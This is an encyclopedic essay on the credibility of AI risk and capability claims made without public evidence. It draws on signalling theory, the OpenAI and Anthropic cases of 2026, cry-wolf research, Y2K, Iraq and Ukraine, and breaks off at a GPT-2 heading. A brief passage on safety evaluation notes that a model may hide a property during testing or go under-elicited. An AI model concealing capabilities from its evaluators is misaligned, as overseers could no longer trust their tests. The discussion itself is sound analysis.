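# Credibility of public AI risk and capability claims made without public evidence

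## Claims, evidence and credibility

Governments and companies that build advanced AI systems regularly tell the public what those systems can do or might soon do. Some of these claims come with evidence, such as a paper or a test that anyone can rerun, but many do not. A company may announce that an unreleased model can break into computer networks and withhold the proof, saying it is dangerous. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, withheld a text-writing model for similar reasons in 2019, and by 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were both making such claims about far stronger systems. Legislators, other companies and the public have to decide how much to believe and what to do without seeing the evidence.

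In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". They compare AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions around it, and the manufacturer's publicity about safety adds little. An unverifiable claim is a public statement whose truth outsiders cannot check with the evidence available to them at the time. A claim that nobody can check when it is made may become checkable days later, once the supporting papers are published. Verifiability also depends on the audience, since a few reviewers with drafts may be able to check a claim that nobody else can.

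An unverifiable claim can still be true. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. They add that a fragile claim may be true and useful.

### Five kinds of claim

The easiest claim to support is that a system has some capability, because one good instance is enough. If a model has found a flaw in a program, it can find such flaws at least sometimes. Seth and Sankarapu list the presence of a capability among the things that ordinary testing can establish. A single instance doesn't show how often the model succeeds or at what cost.

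Showing that an AI capability is dangerous takes more evidence than showing that it exists. Someone must be able to use it to cause harm despite existing defences, and more easily than with the tools already available. Researchers call this advantage "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with the AI system than without it. A laboratory demonstration shows that the capability exists, but often provides no evidence that the other conditions are met.

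A developer may also make a precautionary claim, that it cannot rule out a danger. The claim describes the developer's own knowledge, and it is true whenever the tests were too weak to settle the matter. Both a careful developer with alarming results and a careless one with hardly any results can make it honestly. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what each had tried and what result would have ruled out the danger.

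An assurance of safety asserts that something is absent, which is harder to establish than presence. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Even without deliberate hiding, inferring "the model cannot do it" from "the model failed our test" requires several assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list in *Declare and Justify*. The testers must have thought of every route to harm, success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one, and the testers must have elicited the model's best performance, which they may fail to do if they do not know the right techniques. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify them for systems that act on their own.

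Forecasts are the fifth kind. Events will show whether they were right, though usually after the decision they were meant to inform. A forecaster could earn trust with a good record, but, as Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024, no such records existed for predictions based on AI tests, and there may not be many generations of models in which to build one before dangerous models arrive.

People easily confuse these kinds of claim in public debate. Headline writers turn a developer's "we cannot rule it out" into "it can." The developer may be content with that headline, but critics then treat the absence of a catastrophe as refuting a claim the developer never made.

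### Reasons for keeping evidence private

Speakers who withhold their evidence usually give one of four reasons, and an outsider can check them to very different degrees.

The most serious argument for withholding evidence is that publishing it would help attackers. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, make an exception for material that would alert malicious actors to new threats. An outsider can judge whether details on a subject could help attackers, but only someone who has read the withheld details can judge whether they would.

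The second reason for withholding evidence, that it describes unrepaired software flaws, applies only until the maintainers issue a repair. Anyone can then compare the repair with the original claim. In the meantime, a developer can publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from the secret document. This can later prove that the document existed at the time and hasn't changed, but not that its contents are correct.

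A company's claim that evidence is commercially sensitive is much harder to test. Outsiders can see that the company has secrets worth protecting, but they cannot tell whether the withheld evidence is a trade secret or just embarrassing.

When evidence is classified, an outsider can at least establish that an authorized official imposed the secrecy, and legislators can ask to see the evidence. On 30 November 2026, for example, two members of the US House of Representatives requested a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and several federal agencies on whether AI could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Such a briefing lets more people see the evidence, but everyone else still depends on what those who have seen it choose to say afterwards.

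### What a warning is worth

How far should a warning move someone who cannot inspect the evidence? Elementary probability gives an answer, provided that the listener can supply three numbers. Let p be the chance of danger before anyone speaks, h the hit rate (how often the speaker warns when there is a danger) and f the false-alarm rate (how often the speaker warns when there is none). Belief after a warning is then

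hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, so p is 5%, and a speaker warns about 45 of those 50, so h is 90%. If f is 10%, the speaker also warns about 95 of the 950 harmless models. Only 45 of the 140 warnings are then right, so a listener should be about 32% confident in any one of them. If f is 50%, there are 475 false warnings, and the listener's confidence should drop to about 9%.

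Whether a 32% chance of danger is enough to justify acting depends on how much harm acting would do. If it would do a fifth as much harm as the danger itself, acting is justified whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20%.

| False-alarm rate f | Belief after a warning | Worth acting at a fifth of the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | Yes |
| 19% | 20% | Break-even |
| 50% | 9% | No |
| 90% | 5% | No; the warning carries no information |

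The speaker in the first row deserves attention even though roughly two out of three of that speaker's warnings are false, so an audience that expects most warnings to come true will wrongly dismiss them. Credibility matters mainly for expensive precautions, since one that costs a fiftieth of the loss is worth taking at p = 5% without any warning.

It is hard to estimate f because the audience must learn, case by case, whether there was a danger, and when the evidence is secret it often never does. Counting the warnings does not help, because different values of f can produce the same count. The speaker in the first row issues warnings for 14% of models. A speaker who never raised a false alarm would reach the same 14% if about 16% of models were dangerous, as would a speaker who raised only false alarms if none were.

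Even if the evidence eventually comes out, it may not show whether a warning was justified. When a warning leads people to take precautions and nothing happens, the averted danger looks just like a false alarm, an effect called the prevention paradox. Weather forecasters can at least count the predicted storms that never came, and research on the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a source after it raises false alarms, draws on fields that keep such counts.

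Without a record, listeners judge a warning by the speaker's motive. Some think an AI company would warn whether or not there was a danger, because the warning advertises a powerful product or invites rules that burden its rivals. They will set f about as high as h, and the formula will return the belief they started with, as in the last row of the table. Others think warnings drive away the company's customers, so they will set f low and take the same announcement seriously. Neither group can show that the other is wrong, because the outcomes that would settle the question are missing, so much of the argument about AI warnings is about the people who give them.

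### Cheap talk, costly signals and silence

Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose motives are known to be biased. The founding paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), analyses "cheap talk", which means statements a speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not they are true.

In a standard example from their model, the level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the speaker knows it. The audience wants to match its precautions to the danger. The speaker wants precautions to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, and the audience knows this. The audience therefore can't rely on exact figures, because the speaker would inflate them if it did. Coarse messages can still be informative. Suppose the speaker says "low" when the danger is below x and "high" when it is above. The audience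 responds with the midpoint of each range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". For the border to hold, a speaker who knows the danger is exactly x must find the two responses equally good, so the speaker's preferred level, x + b, must lie halfway between them. That gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias b of 0.1, the border between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3. "Low" is fairly precise, but "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, and the audience responds as if the danger were 0.65. No finer vocabulary works at that level of bias, and once b reaches 0.25 the speaker can convey nothing. A speaker who has seen a danger of 0.95 is worst served, because a speaker who has seen one of 0.35 would use the same words. For a speaker who leans towards reassurance, the reverse holds, and "safe" becomes the vague word.

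Repeated dealings can make an adviser more credible, up to a point. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel models an adviser who may be a friend, with the same interests as the audience, or an enemy, with opposite ones. An enemy gives accurate advice when little is at stake to gain trust, then deceives the audience when the stakes are high enough to justify losing it. A good record on small matters is therefore weaker evidence about large ones than it seems. The model also assumes that the audience learns, after each piece of advice, whether it was accurate. When the evidence stays secret, that assumption fails and the adviser cannot build a reputation for accuracy.

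A speaker can also make a claim more credible by doing something expensive. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that schooling could reveal a worker's ability even if it taught nothing, so long as it cost able workers less than others. In his example, employers pay able workers 2 and the rest 1, and a given amount of schooling costs the able half as much. If employers demand schooling that costs a less able worker 1.5, able workers pay 0.75 for a raise of 1, while the others skip it because it costs more than the raise. Similarly, a sacrifice of any size makes an AI warning more credible only if a speaker who did not believe the warning would refuse to make that sacrifice. Delaying a finished, profitable product for months meets this condition if the developer loses more in sales than it gains from the publicity. If the product was unfinished anyway, or too costly to run,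 the same delay is very little evidence that the developer believes its warning.

Sceptics of AI warnings can draw on a third result, from Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In a simple example, each seller has a true quality score between 0 and 100 and can publish it at no cost. If buyers assume that silent sellers average 50, every seller above 50 publishes. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish as well, and so on until buyers assume that any silent seller has the lowest score. Sceptics can likewise argue that a developer with good evidence of danger would publish it, so a developer that publishes none has none.

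The reasoning holds only if disclosure does the speaker no harm and the audience can check what it sees. Evidence of a dangerous capability can break the first condition, since the stronger it is, the more harm its publication may do. Let the strength of the evidence be v, between 0 and 1, and suppose the speaker loses a share k of v by publishing. If everyone is silent, the audience assumes the average, 0.5. A speaker with the strongest possible evidence would get 1 − k by publishing and 0.5 by staying silent, so once k reaches one half, even that speaker has no reason to publish, and the audience cannot tell from silence whether the evidence is overwhelming or absent.

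This defence covers only what would be harmful to publish. A developer can often describe its tests without revealing the dangerous details, or show those details to a few reviewers. In some cases a better option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a mathematical statement without learning the secret behind it. Google's researchers used one in March 2026, when they estimated what a quantum computer would need to attack the signatures that protect cryptocurrencies. They published the proof and withheld the attack circuits; sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) reproduces their explanation. When cryptographers on a mailing list asked about independent review, Ivezic (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, replied that they could verify the claims about the circuits without having them. The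 method suits precise statements about a computation, and nobody knows how to put a claim like "this model would help a terrorist" in that form.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Mathematical proof is probably the best example of evidence that outsiders can check without access to the model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In Lean, the theorem and each step of its proof are written formally, and a program checks every step against fixed rules. Anyone can run the program and get the same result, whether or not they trust OpenAI. About 42% of the main results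 have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The manuscripts also faced ordinary scrutiny. OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and OpenAI revised 14 others. This was embarrassing, but it gave the audience a growing count of which claims were wrong, which they lack when evidence is secret. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, Infobae reported, and worried mainly about the majority that had no Lean version.

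A Lean check establishes only that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, so a person still has to confirm that these match what the paper claims. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two. Lean also does not establish that a result is new or that the question was important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out about the October release.

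The claim about the model is harder to check than the theorems. Outsiders cannot run the model, so they have only OpenAI's word that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. They also need to know about failures. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had spent money on without getting a solution. In October it improved on this by reporting that it had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, which works out at one group of results for every eleven problems. Sutherland reasonably wants the list of unsolved problems too, because nobody can tell from the total alone what kind of problem the model fails to solve. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted also asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result, according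 to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Still, the manuscripts are strong evidence of capability. Correct proofs of open problems are very hard to fake, and a company without an unusual system would find it even harder to produce hundreds of them within weeks.

On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical groundwork of particle physics, exists in the rigorous sense, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private. Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists would decide what to do with the proof and first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. The need to check the proof is a reasonable ground for delaying its release, but it does less to justify announcing the result before the check was complete.

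### The cryptographic finding of 30 November 2026

A month later, Anthropic made a claim about lattice cryptography, a field where a mathematical result can be a security warning. Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers developed it to withstand quantum computers, and in 2024 the US standards institute NIST adopted two lattice schemes, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

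For several days, the public heard alarming claims about an encryption breakthrough but had no evidence to check. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic had privately shown its findings to several cryptographers in November, and that on 26 November *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a major theoretical advance that would not endanger systems in use. That Sunday, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), an Anthropic security engineer, Steve Weis, linked to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, then said that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. The site mentioned preparations for a significant incident, according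 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. Readers who wanted reassurance had to rely on people who had seen a draft but could not share it.

On Monday night Anthropic published four papers produced by unreleased Claude models. One gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind the two standards. It is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster when the keys are large enough. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than known attacks, which are also impractical. Independent reviewers estimated that it would need at least 2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 302 digits, of either quantum bits, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), or quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal. No machine that could meet either requirement is conceivable.

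From then on, anyone with the training could read the papers and test the argument. People other than the claimant also examined the practical danger and rejected it. The review group's 21 cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, concluded in a 1 December analysis that the hardware was far out of reach, MeriTalk reported.

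The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had tested whether the method could be extended into a practical threat and that "it could not". Because this is a claim that something can't be done, its weight depends on how hard Anthropic tried. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group expects improvements to the attack soon and leaves open whether they could ever reach the real standards. The same article quotes Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits, who said that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist. Outsiders also cannot confirm how much of the work the unreleased models did.

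Some of the reaction was harsh. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the finding a nothingburger that had scared people for no reason. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to say that cryptocurrencies were unaffected. Anthropic as a company had not warned of any practical danger, but it was blamed for a false alarm anyway. It had decent reasons for waiting, since this gave outside cryptographers and the US government time with the drafts, and a hasty assurance might have proved wrong. But as soon as the rumours began, Anthropic could have said that reviewers had so far found no threat to systems in use, which would not have helped attackers.

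## What false alarms and secret evidence did to trust in other fields

If the public took Anthropic's cryptographic finding for a false alarm, people may pay less attention to the next warning. Most research on this cry-wolf effect concerns tornado warnings in the United States, where roughly three in four warnings are false. Meteorologists call that share the false-alarm ratio, which differs from the false-alarm rate f used earlier. In the example of the 1,000 AI models, the speaker with an f of 10% had a false-alarm ratio of 68%.

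### Electric shocks and icy roads

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early laboratory work on false alarms. In the basic experiment of *Cry Wolf* (1984), he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them with another. Their heart rates rose less the second time, which he called the false alarm effect.

An earlier experiment shows that heart rate is an imperfect measure of belief. In 1971 Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half also had to do a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. After the task, their heart rates showed less fear than those of the people who had only waited. Nobody had given them a reason to doubt the shock, and they had apparently relaxed because the task was over.

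Outside the laboratory, acting on a warning usually takes time or money. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, included a monetary cost in their experiment. Students played the manager of a road-maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they could spread salt for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

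A computer aid advised most of the students, but the researchers varied its threshold between groups so that some received many more false alarms than others. Some students also saw the probability of frost. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the results for 354 students. The last two columns of the table show compliance scores for advice alone and then for advice with a probability. A score of 1.00 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of a group that never saw it.

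| Aid advises salt from | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Frosts missed, of 18 | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but added four missed frosts. It made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing students the probability of frost while keeping the 20% threshold removed no false alarms, yet compliance rose and the expected cost of an average decision fell from about $1,050 to $991. The aid with the fewest false alarms had the least influence, presumably because its advice was repeatedly to leave the roads unsalted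 on nights when frost was fairly likely.

Researchers cite this experiment both for and against a cry-wolf effect. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, which reprints a press release, quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as claiming the first controlled evidence of the effect on weather decisions, though a moderate one. They were comparing the 10% and 20% thresholds. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, count the same paper as evidence against the effect, because lowering the ratio below 64% did not help. Both readings are fair. An aid that advised salt on 56 nights out of 60 gave the students almost no information, and they noticed.

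People also treat an alarm differently when they can check it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek tested this in four laboratory experiments with simulated alarm systems. When at least half the alarms were false and participants could not check them, most participants left many alarms unanswered. This effect was much smaller when participants had access to information about whether an alarm was valid. People who hear a warning based on secret evidence don't have access to that information.

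### Tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, examines whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. It controls for factors such as the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. Where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. These differences are large, but the casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for some reason the model leaves out.

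*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 804 households by telephone about what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. The calls came within a month, while people could still remember. Households in counties with higher official false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The coefficients imply that for every ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower and the odds of taking shelter about 39% lower. Only 11% of the sampled numbers produced an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

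Lim and colleagues found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado alerts. They ran four online surveys in twelve southeastern states in 2016 and kept 4,049 responses. The official false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person reported having acted on an alert. People who believed the ratio was higher were more likely to report having acted, with about 8% higher odds for each additional ten percentage points.

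The disagreement arises partly because hardly anyone knows the real false alarm ratio. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, people put it at 39% on average, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and people's estimates were uncorrelated with the true ratios. About 65% of the people whom Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the ratio exceeded 50% in most of their areas. The National Weather Service issues the warnings but does not tell the public afterwards which ones were false. Trainor and colleagues found that people sheltered less where the official ratio was higher, but that the ratio people perceived made no difference. Their findings don't explain why. People may form habits from experiences they never count, or the counties may differ in some other way.

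Trust is easier to connect with how accurate people think warnings are. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in a large regional survey that people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical emergency. These perceptions partly reflected the real local record. But trust may also affect perceptions. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters perceived fewer false alarms, perhaps because they forgave them. The survey answers about protective action are also weaker evidence than observations of what people do in real emergencies.

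The puzzling result in the 2019 surveys may have a similar explanation. People who often take shelter have more chances to notice that no tornado came, so caution could lead people to perceive more false alarms, rather than perceived false alarms making them more cautious. The surveys were also less likely to detect an effect of the official false-alarm ratio, because about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

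Later work has not settled the matter. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) cite both the findings of reduced trust and sheltering and a 2016 study by Lindell and others that found no effect on people's intentions to shelter. A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but it is much weaker than in the fable, and many Americans still respond to warnings that are wrong three times out of four.

Warning less often to avoid the effect can mean missing more real threats. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that by 2017 tornado forecasters were issuing fewer false alarms but also missing more storms and giving shorter notice. Simmons told the newspaper that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning and that their skill had not changed. He saw merit in the trade-off, given what he and Sutter had found about casualties.

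### Near misses and plain mistakes

The official definition of a false alarm covers both a storm that nearly produced a tornado and a warning that had no good basis. The public often separates the two. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without just cause. A few of the second group spoke of lies. Nearly 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. The distinction mattered to respondents, but their definitions did not predict whether they took protective action.

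Even a simple mistake can do harm. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly alerted residents to an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. UCI News reported that researchers analysed more than a million tweets by people probably living there and found that many stayed anxious after the alert proved false. Tornado false alarms seem to be easier to bear. People surveyed by Lim and colleagues said they mostly felt relief and gratitude, with no significant increase in anger. A false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, 58% said, while about 44% said it would make them more critical.

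*False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who run warning systems, sensibly recommends explaining why errors occur and telling the public what is still unknown. Breznitz had already devoted a chapter to whether explanations could restore credibility. The road-salting experiment, however, most clearly supports a different remedy, stating a probability. This also makes a later false alarm easier to forgive, because a forecaster who said 30% has not made an obvious mistake when nothing happens.

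### The year-2000 computer problem

The engineers who repaired computers before 1 January 2000 struggled to prove that they had prevented anything, an example of the prevention paradox.

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A program that subtracted dates could miscalculate a person's age, a loan's interest or a product's expiry. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem. When 2000 arrived, power stations and banks kept working, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax. Some of the engineers replied that their work had prevented the failures.

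Both explanations predict a quiet night, so a quiet night could not show which was right. Suppose someone is 50% confident that the danger is real, and thinks a real danger would cause visible failures in 80% of unrepaired organizations but only 5% of repaired ones. Seeing no failures at a repaired organization should lower that confidence only to about 49%, while seeing none at an unrepaired one should lower it to about 17%. The useful evidence therefore comes from organizations that took no precautions, and from what engineers found before they made repairs.

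Some of that evidence shows the fault was real. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his tills, which crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Other organizations set the clocks on test machines forward and watched programs fail. A few faults were still unfixed in 2000, when a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

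The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending on Y2K repairs had been unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had made little effort came through without serious trouble. Defenders of the repairs can answer that these organizations ran fewer old programs of their own and benefited from software that large suppliers had already corrected. A small shop could also wait for a program to fail before fixing it, which would have been unsafe for a bank. These are good reasons for banks to have made repairs, but they don't support the predictions of general collapse. Most likely, the fault was real and widespread and needed expensive repair in some systems, but the most alarming forecasts greatly exaggerated its effects.

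An organization that expects the same dispute can prepare by having its engineers record each fault, and what it would have done, before they repair it. They can also keep an unrepaired copy running where it can do no harm and see what happens when the date arrives.

### Iraqi weapons, 2002–2003

Governments have often asked the public to believe warnings based on secret intelligence. The best-known failure is the American and British governments' case for invading Iraq. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and presented drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He assured the Council that solid sources supported every statement.

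The audience could see the drawings but could not assess the sources they were based on. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and CIA analysts had not interviewed him before the speech. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that a white paper published in October 2002 had dropped qualifications that appeared in the classified estimate, so the public received a more confident account than the government's analysts had written.

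Before the war, outsiders had one way to check the claims, through the UN inspectors who had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. He added that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with full access and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of the weapons. The warning was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the invasion could not have averted a danger from stockpiles that did not exist when it began.

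Later opinion depended largely on how people judged the Bush administration's motives. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the administration had deliberately misled them rose from about three in ten in mid-2003 to just over half by late 2005. Even after the search for weapons of mass destruction, half of American adults in a July 2006 Harris poll still believed that Iraq had possessed them when the war began.

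The loss of trust also affected later warnings by other people. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action after a chemical attack near Damascus. He had been a backbencher in 2003, but he still had to answer for another government's false alarm. He told MPs that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272. Many MPs also doubted that an attack on Syria would do any good, so Iraq alone does not explain the result. The following month, UN inspectors confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin in the Damascus attack, though their mandate did not let them say who had used it.

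### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022

The memory of Iraq was still an obstacle when American officials began warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. In December 2021 the *Washington Post* published an American assessment, with satellite photographs, that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Over the following weeks the American and British governments released intelligence about specific plots and about politicians Moscow might install in Kyiv, but withheld the intercepts and human sources.

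Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps, so anyone could see that the forces were in place, but outsiders couldn't verify what Russia intended to do with them, which was the disputed part. On 3 February 2022 the State Department said that Russia planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked the department's spokesman for evidence. The spokesman offered the declassified statement itself, and Lee reminded him of the claims about weapons in Iraq.

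On 17 February the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, raised the comparison himself at the Security Council. He described the steps he expected Russia to take and said he would gladly accept criticism if no invasion came. This was riskier than a vague warning, because everyone would soon see whether he was right. He looked vulnerable for a few days, because news reports had named 16 February as a likely date for the attack and none had come, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

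The invasion confirmed the main warning but not all the claims made alongside it. The staged film never appeared, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the disclosure made it useless or Russia was never likely to use it. American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had been right about Russia's intentions, but that was little evidence that they could judge the fighting strength of the two armies.

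The warnings earned the Americans some credit with other governments. In March 2022 General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right and that French intelligence had thought an invasion would cost Russia too much. His statement is evidence of trust among allied officials, who had secret information of their own, but weaker evidence of trust among the wider public. Besides being less accurate, the 2003 warning supported a war that the people making it wanted to start, while in 2022 Blinken could say he was trying to prevent one.

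### Limits of the comparison with AI

People in tornado country may hear dozens of warnings and see within hours how each one turned out. An AI developer gives far fewer warnings, and a short record is a poor guide to a speaker's reliability. The earlier speaker with the false-alarm ratio of 68% has about a 31% chance of being wrong three times in a row, but only about a 2% chance of being wrong ten times in a row. Ten straight false alarms would therefore be much stronger evidence against that speaker's reliability than three, though the public may well lose patience after three.

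AI systems also change between warnings, whereas tornado forecasters face the same kind of storm each spring. If a developer wrongly says that one model could help criminals break into banks, the same warning may be true of a stronger model a year later. Forecasts don't affect tornadoes, but attackers and defenders respond to AI warnings, as the Russian government could respond to American disclosures, so a warning can change whether the harm occurs.

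Disputes about chemicals and medicines are a closer comparison for warnings that take years to resolve. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings about technologies of the 1950s and 1960s, including the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate and the contraceptive pill. He looked for features visible at the start that separated true warnings from false ones, including the original source, the biases of the main promoters and the press coverage. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he chose cases a generation old so that scientists would have had time to reach a judgement on many of them. A warning about a chemical can be judged with 30 to 50 years of hindsight because the chemical stays the same, but a developer may withdraw an AI model within a few years, before anyone has established what it could have done.

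The source of the warning matters too. An AI company may be warning about a system it built and profits from, whereas the National Weather Service neither causes tornadoes nor profits from them. A household deciding whether to spend half an hour in the basement also has an easier choice than a legislature deciding whether to restrict an industry, so household responses to tornado warnings may not predict how legislatures respond to AI warnings. Surveys and experiments on AI warnings are more direct evidence, but they are much newer.

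Adding probabilities to warnings, the most promising remedy from the weather research, may not work as well for AI. LeClerc and Joslyn could give students a useful probability of frost because meteorologists can check their forecasts against what happened on thousands of past nights. If frost follows about 30% of the forecasts that give it a 30% chance, people have good reason to trust that number. An AI developer can attach a percentage to a warning about a new capability, but without a comparable record nobody can tell whether it is better than a guess.

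## GPT-2, the model OpenAI withheld in 2019

GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, was the subject of the best-known supposed false alarm in AI. A language model predicts the next word of a text, so it can continue any passage a user types in. OpenAI described GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version for nine months. Because OpenAI then released it, outsiders can judge this warning better than most.

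### The announcement

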